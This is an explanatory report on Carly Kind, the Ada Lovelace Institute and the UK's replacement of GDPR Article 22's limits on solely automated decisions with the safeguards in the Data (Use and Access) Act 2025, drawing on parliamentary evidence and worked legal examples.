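# Carly Kind and the Ada Lovelace Institute on UK data protection reform and automated decisions

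## Who Carly Kind is, and what the law said about automated decisions

Carly Kind is a human rights lawyer who directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body concerned with data and artificial intelligence, from July 2019 to February 2024. During her tenure, the UK left the European Union and kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in its own law as the UK GDPR, which ministers then set out to loosen. One rule they wanted to change was Article 22, which restricted when organisations could leave important decisions about people to a computer alone. Kind and her colleagues argued that weaker limits would make the use of AI less accountable. In *Data: a new direction – government response to consultation* (2022), ministers described the inherited rules as holding back business and research, and promised to relax them while keeping standards of protection high. Parliament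 replaced Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act).

### Kind and the institute

Kind became director of the institute on 15 July 2019. She had been Legal Director of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance by states and companies. From 2015 to 2019 she worked as an independent consultant to human rights organisations, foundations, international bodies and private firms, according to Mark Dreyfus in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*. As a consultant, she advised a UN Special Rapporteur on a 2018 report about AI and freedom of expression, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

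Kind left the Ada Lovelace Institute in February 2024. Fran Bennett was already interim director when the Nuffield Foundation announced the departure in *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Kind became Australia's Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024, for a five-year term according to AFIA's *Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner, OAIC*. She regulates how organisations under the Australian Privacy Act handle personal information. Dreyfus, then Australia's Attorney-General, presented her appointment as the return of a separate post that an earlier government had abolished. Angelene Falk, the Information Commissioner, carried out the role until Kind arrived, so the foundation was not quite right to call Kind the country's first Privacy Commissioner.

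The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, founded the institute in early 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. In an article for the Royal Society (2020), Kind traced the idea to a 2017 report by the Royal Society and the British Academy that called for an independent body to watch over the use of data. The foundation announced the institute in the same month that a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, and amid revelations about Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the foundation, observed that public scrutiny of such technologies often began only after something had gone wrong. The institute was meant to start that scrutiny earlier, by researching how data and AI affect different groups in society and by involving the public in discussion of the ethics.

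Most of the Ada Lovelace Institute's money comes from the Nuffield Foundation. The institute's *Our funders* page also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. The MacArthur Foundation's page *Nuffield Foundation* records a two-year grant of $500,000 made in 2023 to support the institute. No technology company appears among these funders. But techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, was one of the institute's founding partners, alongside the Alan Turing Institute, the Wellcome Trust and several learned societies. Antony Walker, then techUK's deputy chief executive, welcomed the institute as a complement to regulation that could help innovation.

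The institute does not campaign against the use of data, and Kind's own writing supports using it. In the Royal Society article she called data "our most important public good" and complained that companies were withholding data that researchers and public bodies could use. She also wrote that Britain would need a new national vision for data regulation after Brexit, covering both the protection of data and their use for public benefit. Kind therefore wanted reform before ministers had published any proposals, but she disagreed with them about its direction.

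### Some terms of data protection law

A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. A bank that takes loan applications online is the controller of the applicants' data, even if it pays another firm to run the website.

Special category data are the personal data that the law treats as most sensitive, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. One example is a diabetes diagnosis in an employee's sickness record.

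Legitimate interests is a legal ground for using personal data without consent. A shop that screens online orders for signs of card fraud will usually rely on it, since the shop has a good reason to screen them and the customer loses little. An organisation can use this ground only if the customer's interests do not outweigh its own. Michael Birtwistle, speaking for the institute in the committee hearing reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), pointed out that an organisation could not count on passing this balancing test every time.

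### The old Article 22, step by step

The EU adopted the text in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and the UK carried it over with small changes of wording. The text's opening paragraph gave people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated ..." if the decision had a legal effect on them or affected them in a similarly serious way. Although this was worded as an individual right, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, understood it as a restriction on organisations that applied whether or not anyone complained. In *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022), the ICO told organisations that they could take such decisions only if one of three exceptions applied. The controller had to find an exception before it switched the system on.

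Under the old Article 22, whether a lender could lawfully issue an instant refusal to someone applying for a loan online depended first on whether a computer had made the decision alone. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. An employee who only types in the applicant's details is not meaningfully involved. Somebody has to consider the computer's result before the organisation applies it, and have discretion to change it. The ICO gives the example of a factory that measures a worker's output automatically and uses a system to calculate the pay for each shift from the figures, which is a solely automated decision. If a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness and the HR manager reviews the record before issuing a warning, the decision is not solely automated.

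Some writers use "automated decision-making" more broadly. Alexandra Sinclair, a research fellow at the Public Law Project who criticised the government's plans in the *Law Gazette*, uses it for any decision in which a computer plays a part. One of her examples is the government system that helps to determine which marriages to investigate as likely shams. The old Article 22 did not apply where an official reviewed the output of such a system and made up their own mind. The rest of data protection law still did. For instance, the organisation needed a legal ground for using the data, and people could object to some kinds of profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to judge or predict something about a person.

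The loan refusal passes this first test, since no human was involved. The decision must also be significant. A ruling on housing benefit has a legal effect because it determines whether somebody is legally entitled to the money. Refusing credit may not change anybody's legal rights, but the ICO counted it as similarly significant, along with using only an online aptitude test to decide who gets a job interview. It considered television recommendations based on past viewing far too minor to count. For cases in between, the ICO advised organisations to consider the effect on a person's finances, health, reputation, job prospects, behaviour and choices. It warned that a decision with little impact on most people could be serious for a child or somebody vulnerable.

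If a decision met both conditions, the lender needed an exception. For a loan, the most likely exception was contract, which allowed a solely automated decision if it was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The ICO took "necessary" to mean less than essential, but automation still had to be a targeted and reasonable way of meeting the contractual purpose, and the least intrusive way that would reasonably achieve it. A lender could rely on this exception even when the score behind the refusal came from a credit reference agency that was not a party to the contract.

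An automated decision could also be allowed by law. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the UK version, under which the decision had to be "required or authorised by domestic law" and that law had to contain suitable measures to protect the person. On the ICO's reading, an existing statutory or common law power could be enough, even if it was not created with automation in mind, provided the organisation could show that automating the decision was reasonable in the circumstances. The ICO's example was a financial firm that searches bank, credit and property records for fraud to meet a general regulatory duty to prevent crime. That is a fairly generous reading of the old Article 22, which critics of the reforms describe as a prohibition.

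The remaining exception was explicit consent. The applicant had to be told in the request for consent that the decision would be entirely automated, and had to agree expressly, for example in a signed statement or an electronic form.

Legitimate interests was not one of the exceptions in Article 22. A controller needed one of those exceptions as well as one of the general legal grounds for using personal data. A company could not hand a significant decision over to a computer just because it had a legitimate interest in processing applications more cheaply.

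The law set further conditions for special category data, such as medical history. Even under the contract exception, the lender's system could consider the applicant's medical history only if the applicant gave explicit consent or the processing was necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The lender also needed suitable safeguards.

Where the controller relied on contract or consent, Article 22 guaranteed the refused applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. (Where it relied on legal authorisation, the authorising law had to supply the protection.) The applicant could therefore ask for a person at the lender to review the case, explain that a missed payment on the credit file belonged to somebody else, and dispute the refusal. The ICO expected the reviewer to have the qualifications and authority to change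 the outcome, and to consider new evidence as well as the original facts. The lender had a month to act on the request, or up to three if the case was complex or the applicant had made several requests. Other articles of the UK GDPR required the lender to tell applicants that it was using this kind of automation and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### From the National Data Strategy to the 2025 Act

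The effort to change these rules took almost five years and outlasted the government that began it.

- 9 September 2020: Boris Johnson's Conservative government published the *UK National Data Strategy*, a policy paper that set out a framework for government action on data.
- 10 September 2021: the government opened "Data: a new direction", a ten-week public consultation on changes to data protection law. It drew 2,924 responses.
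- June 2022: ministers published the government's response, in which they summarised the views they had received and announced which proposals they would pursue.
- 2022: the government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), its draft legislation to carry out the reforms.
- 2023: a second version, the No. 2 Bill, replaced it. By the time of the House of Commons Library briefing by Woodhouse (2023), *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, dated 9 June, MPs had debated the Bill at second reading and examined it in committee. It reached the House of Lords in December, as the papers published by UK Parliament show.
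- 2024: the Bill was still unfinished when Parliament broke up for the July general election, and it lapsed.
- 19 June 2025: the 2025 Act, which the new Labour government had brought forward, received Royal Assent. Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025) describes it as enacting changes under consideration since the 2021 consultation.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the old Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The section came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

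### Who spoke for the institute, and when

Kind gave evidence to MPs on 13 October 2020, in the session published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2020), and to a House of Lords committee the next day, as the Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) records. The government had published the National Data Strategy five weeks earlier and would not open its consultation on data protection law for another eleven months. Her evidence therefore shows what she thought accountability required, but it was not a response to the consultation's proposals.

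Birtwistle gave the institute's evidence on the No. 2 Bill on 10 May 2023. The witness list in the Public Bill Committee's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) lists him as Associate Director for AI law and regulation. Kind was still director, so he was presenting the institute's position under her leadership. The same list includes the regulator, Information Commissioner John Edwards, and an industry representative, Neil Ross of techUK.

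The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), a briefing for the committee stage of the Bill that became the 2025 Act, dates from March 2025. Kind had by then been a regulator in Australia for a year, so the briefing's arguments are those of the institute after she left. It gives Birtwistle's address for enquiries, which shows some continuity of staff.

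## What a person needs in order to contest an automated decision

On 13 October 2020 the MP John Nicolson asked Kind how people could tell that a racist algorithm had discriminated against them. He had just mentioned a system for sorting visa applications that the Home Office had already dropped. Kind told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that a person must first be able to know that an algorithm played a part, which was often impossible at the time. They must then be able to get a human explanation of the decision, query it and obtain a remedy.

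### Knowledge, explanation and remedy

Kind's main example came from local government. She said, without giving a source, that at least 60 UK local authorities were using algorithmic systems to score people for risk, for instance to identify families who might become homeless or children who might need care. The information was not public, and little was known about which authorities used such systems.

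Suppose a council's system gives a family a high score because it has matched them with somebody else's rent arrears. If the parents do not know the system exists, they will assume a social worker's visit is routine and have no reason to ask about a score. If they know about the score but cannot get an explanation, they can say it is wrong but cannot point to the arrears. Even an explanation that reveals the mistake helps them little if nobody at the council has to correct the score or review the case.

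The first step matters most, because nobody will ask for a case to be reconsidered without at least suspecting that something is wrong. A person can sometimes get a remedy without an explanation, since an official could reconsider the case from the beginning. Nicolson told the committee how he had once tested such a suspicion himself. The bill for the health insurance on his mortgage looked too large, so he phoned back, presented himself as heterosexual and got a much lower quote. By his account, the insurer had been charging him more than 200% extra because he was gay. A family cannot test its score from the council in this way, by phoning again and describing itself differently.

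Kind said the GDPR already gave people a right to a human explanation in certain circumstances, but these probably excluded many of her own examples. For example, if a social worker made up their own mind about a family an automated system had flagged, neither the old Article 22 nor the duty to tell people about solely automated decisions applied.

### Why individual rights were not enough

Even people who have all these rights may not use them. Another MP, Alex Davies-Jones, described a nurse who had found a photograph of herself, taken covertly at a Covid testing centre, on sale as a stock image. Kind could not advise on the case, but said that, more broadly, most people do not know their data rights or how to exercise them, and that exercising them can mean going to the ICO or finding a lawyer.

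The ICO could not make up for this either. Kind said that it had in effect become "the regulator for everything", because everything now involves data, and that it did not have enough staff for that role. Tens of thousands of small violations happen every day, and each may matter a great deal to the person affected.

The organisation that uses a system may also know very little about it. Kind warned that a public body might have bought a system from a private company without being able to see how it works (a "black box"), or might have no staff able to test it. The body then cannot tell whether the system is biased or give an explanation to a person who asks for one.

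Some faults show up only when somebody compares the results of many cases. Kind described an American system that recommended patients for further care. Its developers had trained it on insurance data that showed how much patients spent on healthcare. White patients, who generally have better insurance, spend more, so the system recommended further care for them and not for black patients whose cases were otherwise equivalent. A black patient who asked for an explanation of their result might have received an accurate one, with no wrong entry to dispute.

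### Audits, inspection and impact assessments

Kind called that comparison a bias audit, a test of whether a system produces fair outcomes for people from different demographic groups. She told Nicolson that this was technically possible for anyone with access to the system and the skills and powers to test it. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute, who gave evidence beside her, pointed out that an auditor needs to know the ethnicity, sex and other characteristics of the people who have gone through the system, which many digital services do not collect. Tennison also suggested a kind of mystery shopping, in which an outside organisation makes an insurance claim under the name Mohammed and then under the name John and compares the results.

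A bias audit cannot settle whether an organisation should be using the system at all, which Kind called a separate problem. Organisations disproportionately use such systems on groups that have long suffered discrimination, such as benefit claimants, asylum seekers and communities that the police already watch closely. Even a system that treats everyone it scores alike could subject those groups to scrutiny that other people do not face.

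Kind wanted regulators to have the power to inspect algorithms in both the public and private sectors. Besides technical skill, inspectors would need the legal power to demand information and get access to a system, and specific standards to judge it by, since broad ethical principles were too vague. She compared the work to a financial audit, where the auditor interviews people and demands information as well as running technical checks.

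Julian Knight, who chaired the committee, doubted that any regulatory framework could keep pace with the technology. Kind replied that regulation should consist more of processes than of fixed rules, which the next software update would make obsolete. The processes she listed included audits, ways for people to get redress, and impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom a system might harm and how. Jiahong Chen, a researcher in IT law at the University of Nottingham, wanted organisations to carry out these assessments and consult the public before using a system.

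Kind's advice gave a direction for reform but left much of the detail unsettled. An inspector needs a definite threshold for unfairness, yet she was wary of hard and fast rules, and she acknowledged later in the session that people were still working towards a common understanding of what fairness means in technology. She also admitted that regulators could not match the salaries at Google or Facebook, and that nobody had yet worked out how to regulate online technologies.

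### Whether people care

Damian Hinds, a Conservative member of the committee, asked what evidence there was that people cared about the collection of their data. Kind mentioned public surveys. Hinds answered that politicians know the difference between opinion polls and what people do, and he wanted evidence from behaviour. He said people could change their Facebook settings or refuse some types of cookie, and that before Facebook existed they had traded information about their shopping for Tesco Clubcard points.

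Kind rejected the idea that people who use a service don't care how it handles their data. She said that someone who wants to take part in community activities may need a Facebook account, and that Facebook lets users opt out of personalised advertising but not of all data collection. If people have no real alternative to a service, their use of it is poor evidence that they are happy with its terms.

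This answers only part of the challenge, because Hinds had asked about choices that people do have. Kind conceded that she had no survey or other quantitative evidence about those, only the impression that people find them difficult. Her better evidence came from the institute's citizens' juries, in which members of the public deliberate on a question together. Participants wanted organisations to use their data properly and for public benefit, but did not feel in control of who had access to it. The views people reach after long deliberation may not match how they act when they meet a cookie notice. Chen's colleagues had found a similar mixture in interviews with young people, who cared about their data but were resigned to losing control of it.

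Hinds was asking about data collection, however, so his point has less force against Kind's argument about decisions. Tennison observed that people often ignore how their data is used until it has a real effect on their lives. Somebody who accepts every cookie may still object strongly when an automated decision denies them a loan. If people seldom use the choices they have, that is also a reason to depend less on individual choice. Chen drew roughly this conclusion, warning that too much reliance on consent shifts the burden of compliance onto users.

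### Better decisions and public trust

Clive Efford asked Kind about a driverless car that must either hit a child or swerve into other people. She replied that computers would make better decisions than people in some such cases, because they can react faster. Kevin Brennan objected that crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation the pilots could not switch off, had already killed hundreds of people. Kind did not extend her concession to decisions about benefits or jobs. She also made it conditional on people trusting the system, even if it is demonstrably better than a human.

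Kind's example of lost trust was the grading of pupils in England in summer 2020. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to set grades that pupils' university places depended on. Ministers abandoned the results after protests. Kind thought the damage to public trust in statistical models far outweighed what had actually happened. She said there is "no such thing as beta testing on the public", so government must meet a very high bar before it introduces a new system.

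The pupils at least knew that a model had graded them, so they could object. Journalists later asked Kind to name other scandalous algorithms. She told the MPs that she and others could not immediately answer because organisations were so secretive about where they used algorithms.

### The response to the National Data Strategy

While Kind was giving evidence, the government was consulting on its National Data Strategy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) ran the consultation for 13 weeks, until 9 December 2020. One of the strategy's four pillars was "responsible data", which it defined as data handled in a lawful, secure, fair, ethical, sustainable and accountable way that also supports innovation and research.

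The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the consultation and supported the aim of using data responsibly and in the interests of society. In *Delivering responsible data through the National Data Strategy*, it questioned whether the government's priorities would lead to responsible practice, and identified the move from principles to practice as one of the main difficulties. It planned research into practical ways of making algorithmic decisions transparent and into tools for auditing the social effects of data-driven systems. It also intended to study how regulation could help responsible innovation, and how to measure whether data regulation was fit for purpose in relation to innovation. When ministers argued a year later that the existing rules held innovation back, the institute had already planned to investigate whether they did.

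The Ada Lovelace Institute also ran workshops on the strategy with four other organisations. It led the one on responsible data. The Open Data Institute's *Getting data right* (2020) summarises the discussions, but the opinions in it are the participants' own. The speakers came from universities, government, the ICO, campaign groups and companies.

The participants welcomed the government's commitment to greater transparency but thought it needed more work. The public, regulators and researchers need different kinds of information, so a transparency scheme should be designed for all three. It should also cover the whole system around an algorithm, including the values built into it. The participants suggested Helsinki's and Amsterdam's algorithm registers as models. A similar register in Britain would partly address Kind's complaint about local authorities, because residents could look up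 whether their council used a risk score.

Participants insisted that transparency does not amount to accountability, and they wanted the strategy to strengthen accountability more explicitly. They discussed a single public assessment of a system's effects on data protection, equality and human rights. They also found it unclear which values the strategy rested on and what it would trade off against them. One suggestion was for legislation to set precise goals, such as protection against discrimination.

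On innovation, the participants considered data protection law useful to developers because an impact assessment lets them remove a harm before a product reaches the market. They asked for clearer guidance and more cooperation between regulators, and warned the UK not to replace legal data rights with ethical codes or self-regulation. In a related criticism, Tennison had told the MPs that the strategy seemed to treat innovation and responsibility as conflicting aims. The regulator took a similar view of the law's value. According to the ICO's *UK National Data Strategy consultation*, its response focused on how data protection and a flexible regulatory framework would help secure the public's trust.

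The government acted on some of these concerns. By May 2021 its Central Digital and Data Office was developing an approach to algorithmic transparency, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021). Computer Weekly reported that the government's response to the consultation also built on work by the institute and the AI Council, a group of government advisers, though this concerned data sharing rather than automated decisions.

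### Kind's later statements as a regulator

As Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Kind has kept to much of what she told the MPs. In an interview published by the law firm Clayton Utz (2025), she again called it "problematic" to infer people's values from choices they cannot avoid making. She also discussed a new duty to disclose automated decisions, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026), if a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved. Kind expected many organisations to have a poor understanding of where they were using such systems, and hoped the duty would push them to find out. In May 2026, when her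 office began consulting on guidance, she described the change as an important right and protection for consumers. The duty is broader than the old Article 22 in one respect, since it may apply even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. But an applicant cannot learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that a program played a part in their own case.

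## When a computer may decide alone: from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards

In February 2021 Boris Johnson asked three Conservative MPs, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, how Britain could use its freedom from EU rules to encourage innovation and growth, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister welcomes independent report on re-imagining regulation in the UK*. Four months later their Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform recommended abolishing Article 22.

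### The case for change

The taskforce's members thought Article 22 made it "burdensome, costly and impractical" for organisations to automate routine work with AI, because they had to keep separate manual processes, Computer Weekly reported. They proposed testing instead whether automated profiling served a legitimate or public interest. If ministers found that too radical, the members wanted them at least to permit automated decisions and remove human review, according to Tech Monitor. The legal blog Panopticon's *TIGRR Warning* objected that the plan overlooked the lack of accountability Article 22 was meant to address, and would arguably make it worse.

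The government consulted the public on the idea that September in "Data: a new direction", asking how far people agreed with removing Article 22 and allowing solely automated decisions wherever an organisation had an ordinary legal ground for using the data and complied with the rest of data protection law. Open Rights Group's *Removing the Right to Human Review* records that ministers were still gathering evidence. The consultation paper accepted that some high-risk decisions might need human review, but described the existing law as uncertain and a possible deterrent to using AI.

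The technology industry was less eager than the taskforce to remove Article 22. Neil Ross of techUK told Tech Monitor that removal was "not something the industry has been calling for". techUK did support a more permissive version. In its submission to MPs, *Data Protection and Digital Information No. 2 Bill* (2023), it welcomed a distinction between low-risk automation, such as personalised services, and decisions that seriously affect somebody's life, such as those on mortgages or hiring. techUK's *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) repeated the argument with examples. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that its models for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs had cut the processing time for paper letters by 90%.

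These examples show that automation is useful, but they are weak evidence against the old Article 22, which did not restrict letter-sorting or fraud models that only flag claims for officials to investigate.

Legal uncertainty was a better reason for reform. Respondents to the consultation were confused about what "solely" meant and how much human involvement took a decision outside the article. A company that cannot tell whether a rule applies may avoid automation it is entitled to use. But Parliament could have clarified the terms without lifting the restriction. Public Law Project asked for this in *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport’s consultation* (2021), with a definition that would cover decisions where an official rubber-stamps a computer's score.

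### The institute's response and the ministers' compromise

The Ada Lovelace Institute, then led by Kind, held five public events to examine the assumptions behind the consultation. On its page for the first event, *Responsible innovation*, it interpreted the proposals as implying a desire to free data from strong protections and loosen standards to promote innovation. It listed "reforming or abolishing" Article 22 among the proposals.

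The speakers at that event, who gave their own views, questioned whether regulation holds innovation back. Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College London, argued that some innovation creates value while some only extracts or destroys it, and that regulation can discourage the harmful kinds. Ravi Naik of AWO, a digital rights agency, thought better guidance would solve many of the problems the government had identified, and warned that new rules would bring new compliance costs.

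According to Global Data Review's summary, Kind thought the reforms had misdiagnosed the problems with the GDPR. She also saw room for a British answer to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Her evidence to MPs in 2020 suggests two other problems that permitting more automation would not solve: people did not know their rights, and the regulator had too few staff.

In their June 2022 response, *Data*, ministers reported that the "vast majority" of people who answered the question opposed removing Article 22. Respondents called human review a key safeguard, and some feared for Britain's reputation as a trustworthy place to automate decisions. The government dropped the proposal, a decision the Law Gazette described as a concession to public opposition. Ministers also announced in the response that they would recast Article 22 as "a right to specific safeguards, rather than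 as a general prohibition". This accepted half of the taskforce's fallback option by permitting automated decisions but keeping human review.

The DPDI Bill turned this policy into a draft law. Legal Action Group's *New data legislation will weaken our rights* described the relevant clause as reversing the requirement for human oversight.

### Birtwistle's argument

Michael Birtwistle put the institute's case to MPs in May 2023, while Kind was still director. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the hearing, he said the Bill changed the rule from "a sort of prohibition with exceptions" to a permission with some safeguards, except where special category data were involved. He was concerned the change would lead to more harm. He said firms needed to be transparent with regulators, but also to think about safeguards themselves before anything went wrong. Under a prohibition, a firm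 has to do some of this thinking before it can automate.

The Bill's strict limits depended on what data went into a decision. Birtwistle wanted Parliament to consider the output as well, by extending the limits to decisions that involved high-risk processing. An organisation making such a decision would then need meaningful human involvement, explicit consent or a substantial public interest, even if the software used only ordinary data.

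"High-risk" is hard to define. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, had told the committee earlier that morning that Parliament could perhaps provide clearer criteria for the phrase, which the Bill already used elsewhere. Ross said the Bill's risk terms confused techUK's members. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work suggested a more definite threshold for employment, which would cover any decision that affected access to work, dismissal, pay or contractual terms. She wanted such decisions to trigger notice and assessment, but her threshold would also have made Birtwistle's proposal easier to apply to jobs.

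Edwards did not share the institute's alarm. He told MPs that the ICO had obtained significant changes by working with officials, and that he could now support the legislation. When the rule returned in the next Bill, techUK quoted the ICO's assessment that it "strikes a good balance" between the benefits of automation and extra protection for special category data.

### A rejected job applicant under each version

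Suppose a man applies for a job with a warehouse company. Software scores his postcode and work history and emails him a rejection that no person has looked at. This is a solely automated decision, and it is significant because he loses the chance of a job.

Under the old Article 22, the company could not lawfully let a computer reject him unless it first had an ordinary legal ground for using his data, such as legitimate interests, and also met one of the exceptions. It might have argued that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. That argument is plausible if 5,000 people apply for ten jobs, but much less so if twenty apply, because a manager could easily read twenty forms. Otherwise, the company could ask for his explicit consent.

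Under the DPDI Bill, as Birtwistle described it, the company would not have needed an exception. It could have relied on legitimate interests alone if it passed the balancing test and put the safeguards in place. The applicant would then have had to ask for a person to reconsider his case.

The 2025 Act has the same result. Its new Article 22B mainly limits solely automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, and a postcode and work history are not normally special category data. The company can again rely on legitimate interests. It must set up the safeguards, but nobody has to reconsider the rejection unless the applicant asks.

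Suppose the software also takes account of a back injury he mentioned on the form. This is health data, so the old Article 22 required an exception plus either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Birtwistle described similarly strict conditions in the DPDI Bill.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives the company two ways to let the software decide alone. It can get his explicit consent, which must cover all the personal data behind the decision, including his postcode and work history. Or it can show both that the decision is necessary for a contract with him, or required or authorised by law, and that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The company would struggle to show a substantial public interest in filling its own vacancies quickly. Much as under the earlier law, it would therefore have to ask for consent beforehand, which an applicant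 may not feel free to refuse, or involve a manager properly in the decision.

The two kinds of data can overlap. If most people in a district belong to one ethnic group, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, which is special category data. Edwards told MPs that the ICO had fined a company for inferring people's health from what they bought. An employer that deliberately infers ethnicity from postcodes therefore runs a legal risk. It is less clear that Article 22B would apply to software that has simply learned to give some postcodes low scores. Discrimination law would still apply, but the applicant would need some reason to suspect that their postcode had affected the decision. Birtwistle's proposal would avoid the problem if recruitment counted as high-risk, because the strict limits would then apply whatever the data revealed.

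### Whether the old article did much

The change may have removed little protection. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, told Tech Monitor in 2021 that judges and regulators rarely applied Article 22 because many decisions involving AI fell outside it. The warehouse company, for instance, could have avoided Article 22 by having a manager consider the software's score before rejecting the applicant.

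The ICO saw this gap too. In the ICO's *Response to DCMS consultation* (2021), Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, welcomed the chance to review the law. The taskforce wanted to remove Article 22, but the ICO suggested extending it to all automated decision-making, according to Dittel's *Data reform*. That would have included AI that only assists a human decision-maker.

Borgesius did not think Article 22 was worth abolishing. If it applied to so few decisions, he argued, removing it could hardly do much for innovation. The number of court cases also understates a rule's effect, because organisations may comply without a dispute. If Article 22 was as costly as the taskforce believed, some organisations must have been keeping people involved in decisions because of it.

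The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), written after Kind had left, reports that the Italian data protection authority found Deliveroo's automated management of more than 8,000 riders unlawful. The company's platform, Frank, could allow or refuse riders access to work, which the authority considered a significant effect. The briefing also describes a Dutch ruling against Uber and Ola over opaque automated decisions and the profiling of drivers' performance to allocate work. In the Ola case, according to Tech Monitor, the court found that a solely automated decision had reduced drivers' earnings.

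Tech Monitor called this the first time a European court had applied Article 22. By September 2022, Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum had written a report on how European and British authorities were applying the GDPR to automated decisions. It covered credit scoring, facial recognition in schools and gig work, according to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *ILPC Seminar Series on AI and the Humanities* (2022).

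The Italian and Dutch authorities were applying EU law, so their rulings do not determine how British law works, but they show that an article with almost the same wording could cover the software that companies use to manage workers. They are weaker evidence that a ban works better than a permission, because the 2025 Act's safeguards also apply to solely automated decisions with a significant effect. A British court that reached the same findings about Deliveroo's platform could still require the company to provide those safeguards.

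The ban matters more at an earlier stage, when a company is considering whether to automate at all. The institute argued in a 2025 briefing that organisations treat compliance with a prohibition very differently from compliance with a blanket "permission with safeguards". This is plausible, because a company's lawyers have to approve an exception before the system goes live, while a complaints procedure can be added later. But the briefing cites no study of how organisations behave.

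The 2025 Act makes one improvement. New Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, which the old text left to the ICO's interpretation. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling determined the decision. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having an employee approve every score, the Public Law Project's main concern in 2021. Decisions in which a person plays a meaningful part are still outside the rules, although the ICO had wanted to include them.

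### How much the balancing test protects people

The other defence of the new rule is that a company cannot simply assert a legitimate interest. *Data* sets out a three-part test, and the warehouse company would have to pass all of it:

1. It must identify a legitimate interest, such as dealing with applications efficiently.
2. It must show that the processing is necessary for this purpose and that less intrusive means would not achieve it. If only twenty people have applied, it may fail here.
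3. It must weigh its interest against the applicant's rights.

Birtwistle conceded that this test would sometimes stop an organisation. Ministers had also heard that some organisations found it complicated and feared an ICO investigation if they got it wrong, so they asked people for consent instead of relying on legitimate interests.

Edwards confirmed to MPs that the company carries out the test itself, but must be able to justify the result, which the ICO can check in an investigation. Companies also applied the old exceptions themselves, without advance approval. But they had to fit the automated decision into one of those exceptions, whereas now they can weigh their own convenience against the applicant's interests.

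Few organisations will fail the first part of the test. Chris Combemale of the Data and Marketing Association told the committee that "any legal interest could be a legitimate interest", subject to necessity and proportionality. Jeni Tennison, by then head of the campaign group Connected by Data, thought the balance should include public interests too, because data can harm groups as well as individuals. The loss to one rejected applicant may look small beside an employer's savings, but if the software marks down applicants from a whole district, their combined loss is much larger.

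The 2025 Act creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which an organisation can use data without the balancing test. But Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely on this list, even in part. Ministers had suggested preventing crime as one of the purposes. The institute feared in 2025 that future governments would use their power to add to the list, but a longer list would not allow more such decisions. Some other legal grounds, however, have never involved a balancing test, including the one that public bodies use for their official functions.

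In the same briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the reform makes people responsible for enforcing their rights, whereas companies previously had to show why automation was allowed. This overstates the change, because a company still needs a legal ground and must be able to defend it. The old law's contract exception also did not depend on people's agreement, so the institute was wrong to imply that they always had a choice. But it was right that more now depends on the person affected. An employer that could not have met any of the old exceptions may now reject people automatically, and those who want a human to reconsider must ask for it.

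Edwards said that responsibility should not fall solely on citizens, because they know much less than the organisations that use their data. He thought the ICO should act on their behalf. Yet he also told the committee that the ICO's duty to investigate every complaint took up a lot of its resources, which recalls Kind's doubts about whether the regulator could cope.

### How the permission became law

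The Labour government revived the permission in clause 80 of its own Data (Use and Access) Bill. Critics and business lawyers both said the clause loosened the rules. Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where special category data were used. The employment law firm Littler told clients that the new rule made it significantly easier to use automated decision-making in the UK than in the EU.

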